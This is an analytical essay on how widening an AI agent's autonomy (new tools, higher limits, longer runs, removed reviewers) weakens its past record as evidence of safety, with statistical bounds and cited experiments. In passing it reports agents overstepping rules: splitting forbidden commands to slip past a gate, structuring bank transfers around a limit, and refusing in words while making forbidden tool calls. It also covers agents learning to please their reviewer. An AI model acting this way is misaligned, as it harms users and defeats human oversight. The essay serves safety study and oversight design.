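# Widening an AI agent's autonomy as a self-induced distribution shift

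## What an agent's record covers and what a grant of autonomy changes

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by using tools to do things such as run code, send mail, query a database, or issue a payment. It chooses each step, observes the result, and continues until it finishes the task or hands it back, whereas a chatbot answers one message at a time. Companies usually start a new agent with a few tools and a person who checks its output, keep a log, and relax the restrictions once the log looks good. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends roughly this approach, with people overseeing sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

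The agent earned its good log while working under restrictions. If it gets another tool, or loses the person checking its work, it may meet different situations, choose among different actions, or make mistakes that nobody catches. The log is still an accurate account of how the agent performed under the old restrictions, but it doesn't establish how the agent will perform once they are loosened.

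### The refund agent and its record

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. At first the agent reads each complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund, which a clerk approves or corrects. After some months the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 on its own and pass larger claims to the clerk. Later the shop raises the limit to $500. Finally it lets the agent edit account records, such as addresses and payment details. Each of these grants is a *widening*, in which the shop lets the agent do more because it has done well so far.

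The agent's *record* is the log of its actions and their outcomes. Each entry lists a situation (this complaint, this order, this customer's history), an action (refund $30, refuse, pass to the clerk), and a result. The *action space* is the set of actions open to the agent at a given moment. In the first months, none of these actions moves money. The *horizon* is the number of steps the agent takes, or the time it works, before a person checks it. The drafting agent's horizon is a single draft.

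A little notation makes the problem easier to see. Let p(s, a | g) be how often the agent, under grant g, meets situation s and takes action a. Let h(s, a | g) be the chance that this ends in harm nobody corrects in time. The failure rate that matters to the shop is then

F(g) = Σ p(s, a | g) · h(s, a | g),

summed over all pairs of situation and action. A record gathered under the old grant estimates F(old), while the shop's decision depends on F(new). If the pairs that will occur under the new grant also occurred reasonably often under the old one, the record has good *coverage* (statisticians call this support or overlap), and the shop could in principle reweight its old entries to match the new mix. Where a pair never occurred, there is nothing to reweight. Coverage concerns only p, however. The harm term h can move while coverage stays perfect, because it depends on who is standing behind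 the agent.

Suppose that 2% of the agent's drafts are wrong and the clerk catches nine in ten of those. Then 0.2% of cases end in a wrong refund. Without the clerk, 2% would, ten times as many, even though the agent and the complaints are the same. The shop could not have foreseen this increase from a log of final outcomes alone. A log of the drafts before correction would have been much better, but it would still have understated the agent's error rate, because it would count the errors the clerk missed as successes.

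### Autonomy as a setting

The shop could have kept the agent drafting indefinitely, because an owner doesn't have to let a capable agent act alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build on this point in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They distinguish five levels by the role the user keeps. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives direction and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. An observer reads the activity log and has an emergency off-switch. The shop's clerk starts near the operator level. After the first grant, the clerk observes small refunds but still handles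 large ones in person, so one agent can be at different levels for different cases.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from access to tools. An agent that runs all day unwatched with only a calculator has high autonomy but can do little, while an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it asks before using them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first issued in January, makes much the same distinction between "action-space" and "autonomy". A refund limit falls under both, because IMDA counts the transactions an agent may execute under action-space, and human approval for payments above a set amount under autonomy.

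ExxonMobil uses this freedom in two working systems. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it capable of completing open-ended workflows unsupervised, but the company has a person approve consequential actions because an ungoverned repair can corrupt downstream data pipelines. A second system, which helps engineers interpret oil-field reports, is only allowed to advise, although it could technically do more.

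Zheng and colleagues add that an organisation can later move the data system from advising to acting "without re-assessing the underlying capability level". This seems right about capability, since granting permission doesn't change the model, but it doesn't establish that the system will be reliable when it acts. By their own account, failures at the advisory level are bad advice, and at the next level they become unwanted actions. Confidence gained while people executed every recommendation covers only the recommendations. Their procedure does include a separate judgement of whether the risk is acceptable, and the question of fresh evidence belongs there. Feng and colleagues are stricter about changes to the agent's equipment. They propose certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or operating environment can invalidate the certificate,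 though a minor change might qualify for a quicker review.

### Four kinds of widening

A new tool enlarges the agent's action space. When the refund agent gains write access to account records, its log contains no account edits, so its record doesn't cover that action. The extreme case in IMDA's framework is an agent that can use a whole computer and browser, and so can do anything a person could do at that machine. A new tool can also affect decisions the agent already makes. When a customer's address didn't match the order, the agent used to refuse or pass the case to the clerk. It may have an excellent record of passing such cases on, but it built that record when it couldn't change the address itself. OpenAI reports that some deployments manage more than 15 distinct tools while others have trouble with fewer than 10 overlapping ones, which suggests that the effect of adding a tool depends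 heavily on which tools the agent already has.

Broader permissions relax the limits on an agent's tools without changing the tools themselves. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 lets the agent enter larger numbers in the same field. But claims for $400 concern different goods, and customers have more reason to forge a receipt for that amount. Once customers learn the limit, some may claim just under it. The agent's old errors also become more expensive. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a simulated airline service desk and checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and circumvented policies. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, although the newest models broke the rules markedly less often. The new limit raises the most the shop can lose on such an error from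 $50 to $500.

The shop's only evidence of the agent's judgement on $400 claims is the drafts from the first months, because the agent later passed large refunds on instead of drafting them for the clerk to sign. If the agent had kept drafting them, the shop would have current evidence of how it handles claims under the higher limit. In a *shadow run*, which is designed to fill this sort of gap, the agent proposes the actions it would take under wider permissions, and nobody carries them out.

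With a longer horizon, an agent may have taken every individual step many times before. If the clerk reads the log on Fridays instead of after each case, the agent's available actions stay the same, but more of the situations it faces result from its own earlier actions. For example, it might wrongly grant a refund on Monday, leave a note on the account, and treat that note as a precedent on Wednesday. A clerk checking each case would have corrected Monday's mistake, so the record holds hardly any cases that begin from an uncorrected one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failure modes, gives such feedback loops as the reason distribution shift is especially hard for agents, and adds that long runs can exceed the context lengths a model was trained on. The ExxonMobil team limits each component of its data system to chains of three or four steps, citing the limited reliability of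 language models over longer ones.

Removing approvals changes who catches errors, which is the h in the formula, even if the queue and the tools stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues call the human reviewer a "reliability backstop" and credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants that were far from perfect. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Human review can also weaken before anyone removes it. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has been right before, and advises regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

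Actual grants of autonomy tend to make several of these changes at once. When the shop lets the refund agent pay $50 refunds on its own instead of only drafting them, it gives the agent a payment tool and removes the clerk's approval on the same day. If errors then rise, the shop cannot easily tell which change caused the rise.

### A shift caused by the party that relies on the evidence

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations that evidence comes from and the mix it is applied to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. A higher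 refund limit is mostly a covariate shift. The clerk's departure is nearer to a concept shift, since the same action in the same situation now has a different result. A new tool fits neither description well, because it changes the list of possible actions.

Safety engineers deal with shift by specifying an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they claim a system is safe, and they treat the claim as void outside it. Many of the causes that Hodge and colleagues list are external, such as a failing sensor or thicker fog than anyone planned for. Their hospital example is closer to the refund agent. A cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital encounter different distributions because their functions differ. They also observe that deployment environments become less predictable as autonomy rises.

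The refund agent's shift is self-induced because the shop that relies on the evidence also causes the shift. The shop reads the log, concludes that the agent is reliable, and then changes the conditions under which it gathered the log. Unlike with fog, the shop knows when the change will happen and can choose its size. But it grants autonomy only when the record is good, so the record becomes less relevant in just the cases where the shop relies on it. Ordinary monitoring may also miss the change, since the clerk's departure wouldn't itself trigger an alarm for unusual complaints.

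Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, study the reverse case, asking when a fixed grant remains valid as the agent changes by acquiring memories, skills or tools. In their model, the user also sets a *ceiling* at the start, a limit on authority that evidence produced by the agent can never raise.

### Two older ideas

In 2020 two groups of machine-learning researchers described shifts that a system brings on itself. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. A crash-prediction system that trained in summer and then meets snow has undergone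 an ordinary shift, because the snow would have fallen anyway. The paper studies when learners have an incentive to cause such shifts themselves. In small test environments, learners given standard training did not adopt strategies like changing the audience, but adding an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners often produced these strategies, even though the scoring stayed the same. Widening an agent's autonomy requires no such incentive, because the shop moves the agent into new conditions even if its parameters are frozen and its conduct is blameless. Auto-induced shift does still occur within a long run, where a refund the agent gives on Monday affects a case it handles on Wednesday.

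In *performative prediction*, acting on a forecast changes the thing forecast. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that such a forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, because some forecast must then equal the outcome it produces.

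Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* uses D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. It proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and D is not too sensitive, meaning that a small change in the model produces only a small change in the distribution.

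A reliability estimate that prompts a grant is performative in this sense, and acting on it makes it wrong. The shop measures an error rate of 0.2%, dismisses the clerk, and then gets 2%. The published theory does not settle this case because it studies how the world responds when the model changes. Here the model may stay fixed while the grant changes, so the relevant map is D(g). Measuring again under the new grant would eventually correct the estimate, but only by taking the risk that the record was supposed to rule out. It is also unclear whether the sensitivity condition holds. Raising a limit from $50 to $60 is plausibly a small change with a small effect, but it is much less clear in what sense adding write access to accounts would be a small change.

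Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of a new deployment into its risk under current conditions plus the difference that deployment makes. The same identity applies to the shop:

F(new) = F(old) + [F(new) − F(old)].

The record bears directly on the first term, and even there a log with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. How large is the bracketed term for each kind of widening, and so how much does adding a tool, raising a limit, lengthening a run or removing the clerk weaken the record as evidence? If the shop widens the agent's autonomy in stages, gathering evidence at each one before its promotion rule allows the next, can it keep every step close enough to what it has already observed?

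## Statistical theory: what a clean record can and cannot bound

Suppose the refund agent has handled N cases under its present grant and none of them ended in harm. The shop still can't conclude that F(old) is zero. An agent with a failure rate of ε gets through N independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^N, and if ε is small that may well happen. The standard approach is to choose a small probability δ, usually 5%, and find the failure rate at which a clean run of this length would have had exactly that probability:

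(1 − ε)^N = δ, and so ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).

At any failure rate above the bound, the clean run would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians exclude such rates "at 95% confidence". After ten clean cases the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, so the shop cannot exclude that its agent fails a quarter of the time. To lower the bound to 0.5%, it needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 clean cases, which rounds up to 598.

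Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this formula to the commands that agents run on their users' machines. They challenge the common rule that ten clean approvals entitle an agent to act unattended. An operator who tolerates a 5% failure rate would need 59 clean runs, and one who tolerates 2% would need 149. They also warn against reading the 25.9% as the chance that the next action fails. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would put that chance at one in twelve after ten clean runs. A bound on the failure rate per action is also not a bound on the chance of a failure over a year's work. At a failure rate of exactly 0.5%, a thousand unattended actions bring five failures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

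The formula also assumes that the shop fixed N in advance. If the shop restarts the count after every failure and waits for 598 clean cases in a row, even a bad agent will eventually produce such a run.

The more important conditions concern where the cases come from. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) states the same bound as a lemma for "independent episodes drawn from the operating distribution". Two hundred complaints about one courier's strike are closer to a single trial than to two hundred, which is why Taneja and Weber treat N as a minimum. If both conditions hold, the bound applies even if the shop hasn't seen every kind of complaint, because a kind rare enough to be missing from 598 random cases is probably also rare among the next 598. That reasoning no longer holds when a widening changes the distribution, so the shop then has to ask what the log left out.

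### The covered and the uncovered share

Let q be the share of cases under the new grant whose combination of situation and action has no counterpart in the record. The shop knows nothing about failures in that share, so in the worst case all of them fail. For the remaining 1 − q it can use the old bound:

F(new) ≤ (1 − q) · ε + q.

With 598 clean cases and q = 2%, the bound is 0.98 × 0.5% + 2% = 2.49%, about five times the bound the shop had before the grant. Waiting longer under the old grant would hardly lower it, because more clean cases reduce ε but the total can't fall below q. After 100,000 clean cases, ε would be about 0.003% and the total would still be just over 2%.

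The 2.49% is a limit on what the shop can know, not a forecast, because the uncovered cases may all be harmless. The shop also needs to estimate q. For a higher refund limit, it can start by counting the claims between $50 and $500 that already arrive, but that count leaves out customers who will change their claims once they learn the new limit.

The formula applies the 0.5% to the covered cases, which is valid only if the chance of uncorrected harm in each case and the relative frequencies of the covered cases both stay the same. The first condition rules out removing the clerk at the same time. For the second, suppose that 10% of the old cases concerned damaged goods and 90% lost parcels, and that the agent failed on 5% of the damaged-goods claims and none of the others, for an overall failure rate of 0.5%. If the higher limit attracts more damaged-goods claims, until they make up half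 of the covered cases, the failure rate among covered cases rises to 2.5%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of claim. In general, the bound on the covered share can grow by up to the same factor as the relative frequency of the fastest-growing kind of case, which here is five.

### Reweighting the old record

If the shop knows the old and new frequencies, it can correct for the change by multiplying each old entry by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. A damaged-goods entry then counts as five entries, and a lost-parcel entry as a little over half of one. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) show in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the expected value of the weighted average equals the true risk if every kind of case in the new distribution also occurred in the old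 one, and is always too low if some kinds did not.

The average is too low because the missing kinds of case add nothing to the sum. The proof by Fang and colleagues assumes that every case carries at least a little loss. When some cases may carry no harm, the weighted average falls short by exactly the harm in the uncovered cases. That amount may be zero but can't be negative, so any error makes the agent look safer than it is.

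Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add labelled examples from the new distribution. In a toy problem, they trained a classifier on points from the left half of a grid of four squares and tested it on all four. Reweighting failed completely in one arrangement of the classes. Adding one labelled point from each square fixed this, although those four points would have been too few on their own. For the shop, this would mean running some cases under the new grant, or having somebody judge the agent's proposals in a shadow run. They also caution that the usual statistical tests for a change in distribution do not show whether new kinds of case have appeared or old ones have only changed in frequency.

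Reweighting becomes fragile well before coverage reaches zero. *Mandoline* (2021) includes a synthetic experiment in which very few old examples resemble the new ones. The method then puts very high weight on those few, which shrinks the effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each entry's weight. If the shop's log has 1,000 clean entries and only ten resemble the cases that will make up half of the new work, each of the ten gets a weight of 50 and the others get about 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 40.

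Coverage also depends on how finely the shop describes a case. If it records only the amount, a new $40 claim has thousands of precedents. If it adds the product, the customer's history, the wording of the complaint and the state of the account, the claim may have none. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied the same tradeoff in comparisons of treated and untreated people. Adding variables makes it more plausible that the comparison accounts for everything relevant, but makes it harder for the groups to overlap. For the shop, a coarse description makes q look small by hiding differences that may matter, while a detailed one makes nearly every case new.

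The shop also cannot assume that a new case is safe because it lies close to old ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. The old cases sit at odd multiples of a small distance and are all labelled 0. The new cases sit between them, at the even multiples, and are all labelled 1. The two sets are nearly identical by the distance measure common in this field, and no point has changed its label. Yet the best simple rule for the old cases is wrong on almost every new one. Real refund claims are unlikely to alternate like this, but the example shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about how outcomes vary between neighbouring cases. The shop has to get that assumption from outside the log.

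### One more tool

Adding one tool disproportionately increases the number of tool sequences an agent can produce. An agent with ten tools that takes five steps, using one tool per step, can produce 10^5 = 100,000 different sequences. With eleven tools it can produce 11^5 = 161,051. The extra tool adds 61,051 sequences, or 38% of the new total, and none of them can have occurred in the record. For runs of 20 steps, the new sequences make up 85% of the total.

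These figures count possibilities and ignore how often each occurs, so they are not estimates of q. If the agent picked its tools at random, 38% of its five-step runs would include the new one, but only about 5% would if it used the new tool at one step in a hundred. The shop can't tell which figure is nearer because it has no log of the agent's behaviour after the grant.

The old record also missed most of the old sequences, since a log of 598 runs contains at most 598 of the 100,000. This did no harm under the old grant because the next run came from the same distribution as the logged ones. When the shop adds the tool, it loses that protection, and the sequences it never saw become relevant.

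Steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent may have a long clean record of issuing $30 refunds, but if it has just edited the customer's payment details, the same refund may go to a fraudster. Taneja and Weber found a similar problem when testing their own product, a gate that classifies each command an agent tries to run. In three test cases, they disguised the forbidden act of downloading and running a remote program by splitting it into three commands. The gate missed all three cases because no single command was the forbidden one.

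### Choices from a longer menu

The new tool can also change decisions the agent already makes, as with the orders whose address doesn't match. Suppose the agent has a stable ranking of the possible responses. Because it usually passes such cases to the clerk, the shop can infer that it ranks passing them on above refusing. The shop can't infer where "correct the address and pay" would rank, because the agent never had that option. It could rank first, second or last, and all three rankings fit the record equally well. If it ranks second or last, the agent goes on as before. If it ranks first, the agent stops passing these cases on, and the shop loses a safeguard that its record partly depended on.

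So the shop cannot find q by looking only at the incoming complaints. The agent may respond in new ways even to familiar complaints.

Even the assumption of a stable ranking may be too optimistic. A language model usually reads descriptions of its tools as part of its input, so a longer list of tools changes the input in every case and could alter the model's choice between two options it already had.

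### Competence and disposition

The shop may not know whether an agent can use a new tool correctly, for instance whether it enters a foreign address in the right fields. The shop can reduce this uncertainty about competence by testing the agent on copies of real accounts. It also may not know what the agent will use the tool for, and a record of good conduct is weak evidence about that if the agent never had the opportunity to misbehave.

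Suppose there are two kinds of agent. A sound one would edit an account only when the customer has proved their identity. An unsound one would edit any account if that closed the complaint faster. Without write access they draft the same refunds and pass on the same cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the shop has a sound agent are then

odds after the record = odds before the record × P(record | sound) / P(record | unsound).

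Both kinds of agent make the record equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the agent is sound don't change, whether the record has 598 clean cases or 598,000. If the unsound agent sometimes showed its bad disposition under the old grant, for example by skipping steps in identity checks, the ratio would exceed 1 and a long clean record would be some evidence that the agent is sound. The strength of that evidence would depend on how much the bad disposition would have shown with the old tools.

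*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout it. If a training method has no preference among the agents that do well in such an environment, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In one example, an agent is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, which gives the same answers until it meets a bug too subtle for the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is fully capable in the paper's sense ends up imitating the engineer. Similarly, a refund agent trained on the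 clerk's approvals might have learned to draft what the clerk will approve.

The result concerns what training may produce and does not show how likely that outcome is. It also applies only to methods that rely solely on the agent's behaviour, so evidence from inside the model could in principle be used to distinguish the two agents.

Behaviour reveals some traits better than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports using classifiers to infer the assigned profiles of language-model agents from their sequences of actions. The classifiers recovered 97% of the available information about the agents' motivations, such as a drive for wealth, but only 16% of the information about their alignment, meaning the values in their profiles. The agents were playing roles, and better classifiers might recover more. Still, the shop should find it easier to learn from a log what its agent tends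 to pursue than what the agent would refuse to do to get it.

Zhang and Zhang separate an agent's competence from the actions its software makes possible and from the effects the surrounding system permits. They conclude that greater competence is not by itself a reason to permit more. For example, evidence that an agent uses its authority effectively does not establish that it would resist malicious instructions hidden in a document.

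### The reviewer in the record

A record of approved actions is also ambiguous because the agent did not produce it alone. If the agent errs in a share e of its drafts and the clerk catches a share c of the errors, the rate of harm that gets through is e(1 − c). A clean record bounds this product. Suppose the bound is 0.5%. Then e could be as high as 5% if the clerk catches 90% of errors, and as high as 50% if the clerk catches 99%. So the better the clerk, the less the shop can infer about the agent from a clean record, and the more it could lose by removing the clerk.

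Taneja and Weber identify this as the most serious problem with their own promotion rule. Their system counts consecutive actions that a human approved and resets the count to zero after a rejection, so a qualifying run contains only approved actions. Such a run can bound the failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review. Taneja and Weber "know of no way to close that gap from the ledger alone".

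A shop that keeps its rejected drafts can do somewhat better. If the clerk rejected 1.8% of drafts and the shop can bound harmful approvals at 0.5% of all drafts, then the agent erred in at most 2.3% of drafts. But this works only if missed errors are discovered later, say through complaints, and a customer who receives too much money rarely complains. The shop could also add drafts with deliberate errors to the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk catches, to estimate c directly.

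The agent may also influence the evidence. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results, error rates and task histories often come from the same session that would gain authority from them. They accept such evidence as a sign of reliability but not as support for a security guarantee. For a guarantee, they require at least one condition that the agent cannot satisfy with its existing authority, such as an independent evaluator or a fresh signature from a person.

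### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

The arguments so far treat the agent's behaviour in new conditions as unknown. An observer might hope to do better by working out what the agent believes and wants, and predicting its behaviour from that. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can predict this way, under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has an internal model of cause and effect, and always chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff under that model. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has data on the results of every available decision. The agent's model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

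Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree with all the observed data. In the first model, B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An AI with the first model prescribes B and an AI with the second prescribes A, and the observer cannot tell which model the hospital's AI has.

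They then prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. With two treatments and a simple success or failure, the observer adds the share of patients on B who had the relevant blood pressure and recovered to the share of patients on A who had it and did not recover. If the sum exceeds 1, the AI will not choose A. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2, so A remains possible. Neither share can be larger than the share of patients with that blood pressure, so the condition can only hold if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. If they applied to 90% of patients, the two shares might be 0.8 and 0.5, and the observer could exclude A. Coverage therefore matters for predicting the agent's choices as well as for estimating its failure rate. Data from several different environments can tighten the bounds.

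Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has shifted but the observer has no information about how, the observer cannot rule out any decision in any situation, whatever the record contains. Knowing something about the new conditions can make some prediction possible again, which they show for an observer who knows the new distribution of the agent's inputs, such as the blood pressures of an older population. In their own example, however, the bounds still do not rule out either treatment.

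A widening is partly a known change. The shop knows that it raised the limit from $50 to $500, so it is closer to the hospital with the second drug than to an observer who knows only that something changed. It does not know how customers will respond, and the more its case mix depends on their response, the closer it is to the bleak result. The theorems fit a new tool poorly because they assume the same set of decisions before and after the change. If the new tool edits accounts, the observer has no data on the effects of those edits and no reason to think that the agent's beliefs about them are correct.

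"No decision can be ruled out" is also a statement about certainty. For each decision, some internal model fits the data and would lead the agent to choose it, though that model may be wildly implausible. But the bounds assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, which is a strong assumption. Bellot and colleagues relax it by letting the agent pursue a proxy that is statistically tied to the known goal, which widens the bounds. Without any such tie, the record does not constrain the agent's choices. Friedl and colleagues object that a goal can match the intended one throughout training and be unrelated to it afterwards, which is the case the shop would most like to exclude.

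### What generalisation would have to mean

These bounds allow for an agent that fails on every unfamiliar case, but hardly any useful agent does. Trained systems generalise, so a model that handles $40 claims well will probably handle most $60 claims well. An organisation that assumed otherwise would never widen an agent's autonomy. Even Ben-David and colleagues, who write about the impossibility of domain adaptation, acknowledge that animals, humans and machines do adapt to new domains in practice.

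Good evidence supports this reply. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. The method sets a confidence threshold on old data so that the share of cases above it matches the classifier's accuracy, then takes the share of new cases above it as the estimate. Across many kinds of shift, its estimates for image and text classifiers were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The paper also proves that no method can work for every shift, because identical data can be consistent with two different error rates, depending on which relationship between inputs and answers has stayed fixed.

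More recently, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, even for a domain and a way of posing the decision that were new to the predictor. Less capable models were harder to predict. They often required more certainty before acting when a question took the form of a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model they examined. If this trend continues, agents will become easier to predict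 in new conditions as they improve, which the worst-case theorems give no reason to expect.

The result assumes, as the shop would have to, that one stable belief lies behind both the old decisions and the new ones, and that the agent turns belief into action the same way in both. This assumption held for single decisions between two options with clear stakes. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work, and an agent's errors can also build up over a long run. They also found that two runs of the same model can reach different beliefs about the same case. In the two models they examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. Predicting most decisions well is also a lower standard than the shop's. In the transfer tests, the inferred belief accounted for about 60 to 80% of the variation in the best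 models' decisions, and the unexplained variation could easily include a failure rate of 0.5%.

The reply from generalisation can be put into the earlier formula. Suppose the agent fails on uncovered cases at most k times as often as on covered ones. The bound becomes

F(new) ≤ (1 − q) · ε + q · kε.

With q = 2%, different values of k give the following bounds on the failure rate after the widening.

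| Assumption about uncovered cases | 598 clean old cases | 5,990 clean old cases |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than covered cases (k = 1) | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| At most 10 times worse | 0.59% | 0.06% |
| At most 50 times worse | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| No assumption | 2.49% | 2.05% |

Even with a pessimistic k of 50, meaning that uncovered cases are at most 50 times worse than covered ones, ten times as much old evidence cuts the bound to a tenth. Without an assumed limit on k, the same extra evidence barely changes the bound. So critics of the worst-case bounds are right that a long record can be valuable after a widening, provided they can defend a value of k.

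The old record cannot supply that value, because k compares covered cases with cases the record does not contain. Ben-David and colleagues ask that someone who knows the field be able to judge assumptions of this kind. By that standard, a shopkeeper can defend a value of k more easily for a small rise in the refund limit than for write access to accounts. Where fraudsters look for the cases an agent handles worst, k may be very large. Better estimates have to come from agents whose autonomy has already been widened, ideally in experiments that change the available options but keep the task the same.

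## Experiments that add tools and options while holding the task fixed

A researcher can measure how much a new tool changes an agent by giving one model the same requests with and without the tool. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this with a payment tool in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a setting close to the refund agent's. They simulated a bank ledger where one rule limited each transfer to $1,000 and another forbade "structuring", or splitting a large transfer to get round the limit. They tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B.

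The experiment used 250 ordinary requests, 50 of each of five kinds. Each model handled every request in three set-ups: without tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden payments through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them, for a total of 1,500 runs. The rules and prompts stayed the same, and the researchers turned off random sampling of the models' output. The table gives the share of runs that broke the rules, either by giving advice that violated them (without the tool) or by attempting or completing a forbidden transfer (with the tool).

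| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In the text-only tests, only Llama complied perfectly, although Yu and colleagues summarise the results as perfect compliance by both models. The payment tool made no difference to Mistral on plain requests or emergencies, so someone who tried Mistral on plain requests alone would have concluded that the tool was safe.

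Llama broke the rules in 57% of runs with the tool, averaged over the five kinds, and in none of the 250 runs without it. The formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of 1.2% for none in 250, so the rate rose by a factor of at least 48. That is close to the multiplier of 50 that seemed pessimistic when it was only an assumption about uncovered cases. However, the researchers chose most of these requests to be difficult, so the factor could be quite different for an ordinary mix of requests.

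The experiment also compares words with actions, because a model with no payment tool can't make a forbidden payment. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit, but with the permissive tool it sent $1,000 twice. Comparing words with actions makes it harder to isolate the tool's effect on the model, but a shop needs this comparison when its only record is of drafts and it is about to let the agent make payments.

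On the requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs when the system blocked them, but completed them in 41% when the system let them through. Yu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that guardrails hide bad attempts. But the two figures come from separate runs, and Llama had the same information in both until its first payment, so it is unclear why it would break the rules half as often when nothing stopped it. Their advice to count blocked attempts as well as completed harm still seems right.

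### Refusals in chat and refusals with tools

People also rely on a model's record of refusals in chat when they give it tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested how well those refusals carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request came in three matched versions: plain chat, chat with tools such as one for changing a student's grade, and chat with tools and added pressure. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving a required approval field empty.

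The five models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When a model was given matched versions of the requests it had refused, with tools and no added pressure, it made a forbidden call in 10% to 52% of them. Command R had the lowest rate, partly because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Earlier in the year, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had reported in *Mind the GAP* that all six models they tested sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call in the same exchange. Their study covered 17,420 test interactions.

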